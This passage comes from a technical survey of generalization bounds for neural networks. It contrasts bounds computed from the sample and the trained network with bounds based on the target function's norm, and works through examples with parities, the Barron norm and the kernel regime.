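If h itself generated the labels, its risk is 0. If coin flips generated the labels outside the sample, the risk of h is about 1/4 or more. The sample and h are the same in both cases, so any estimate computed from them is also the same, and in one of the cases it is off by at least 1/8.

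Gastpar and colleagues take a broad view of which published bounds this covers and include the path-norm bound, but they acknowledge that other researchers may disagree. They conclude that a tight bound needs assumptions about the distribution or the training method.

A bound with the target's norm contains such an assumption. One cannot compute it from the sample and the trained function, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. Gastpar and colleagues also give an argument that connects the two kinds of bound. Suppose C(h, S) is a valid upper bound on the risk for every function h that fits the sample S, and suppose training returns the fit f̂ with the smallest C. The noiseless target f\* also fits the sample, so

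risk of f̂ ≤ C(f̂, S) ≤ C(f\*, S).

Minimizing an a posteriori bound gives a bound in terms of the target function. The theorems for the smallest path norm and the FP-norm follow this pattern.

The same inequality limits any bound based on a norm of the target. In the example with 2n inputs, every method has an average risk of at least 1/4 over all possible labellings, so the average of C(f\*, S) over those targets is also at least 1/4. A bound of this kind can therefore be small only for an unusual minority of targets, and it explains generalization only when there is reason to think the actual target is in that minority.

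Another theorem lets the estimate depend on the training method too. If a method learns some targets well enough, no estimate of its risk is accurate for all distributions. For parities, the estimate's unavoidable error is 1/4. When there are fewer exact examples than bits, several parities fit all the labels, and any two of them disagree on half of the inputs. The method's risk is therefore either 0 or 1/2, depending on which parity is true, which can't be determined from the sample. For linear functions over a field of 11 elements, two different functions disagree on 10/11 of the inputs, so the unavoidable error is 0.45.

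Knowing the Barron norm would not help here, because all parities of the same number of bits have the same norm. Any valid bound that depends only on this norm must be at least 1/2 at such sample sizes.

### From a certificate to an explanation

An a posteriori bound can certify a given network regardless of how it came to succeed. But a bound that is small because D is small doesn't explain why training moved the weights so little. Göring and colleagues end with a similar open question about their own measure, since they don't know how stochastic gradient descent places images of the same class close together.

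The training settings alone probably do not explain why a network generalizes. Nguwi and Privault bound the weights using the step sizes and the weight decay λ. For example, if the output weights a stay fixed, the norm of the hidden weights tends to at most ‖a‖/λ. This limit holds for random labels as well as true ones. Their n^(−1/2) rate applies to a test set independent of training. For the training data, the rate is n^(−1/(d + outputs)), where d is the input dimension. On MNIST, with 784 pixels and ten outputs, this is 0.986 at 60,000 images, and halving it would take about 10^239 times as many images.

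In two settings the target does supply the missing reason. With a path-norm penalty and noiseless labels, the trained path norm is at most about γ(f\*) in a wide network. In the kernel regime, the setup of Arora and colleagues has ‖a‖ = 1, and the hidden weights move a distance √V, where V is their label-based measure. It follows that

D ≤ √V ≤ ‖f\*‖,

with the kernel norm on the right. The KL in the PAC-Bayes bound is likewise at most ‖f\*‖²/(2s²). So in this regime a small target norm guarantees that the measured quantities will be small, before anyone has trained the network.
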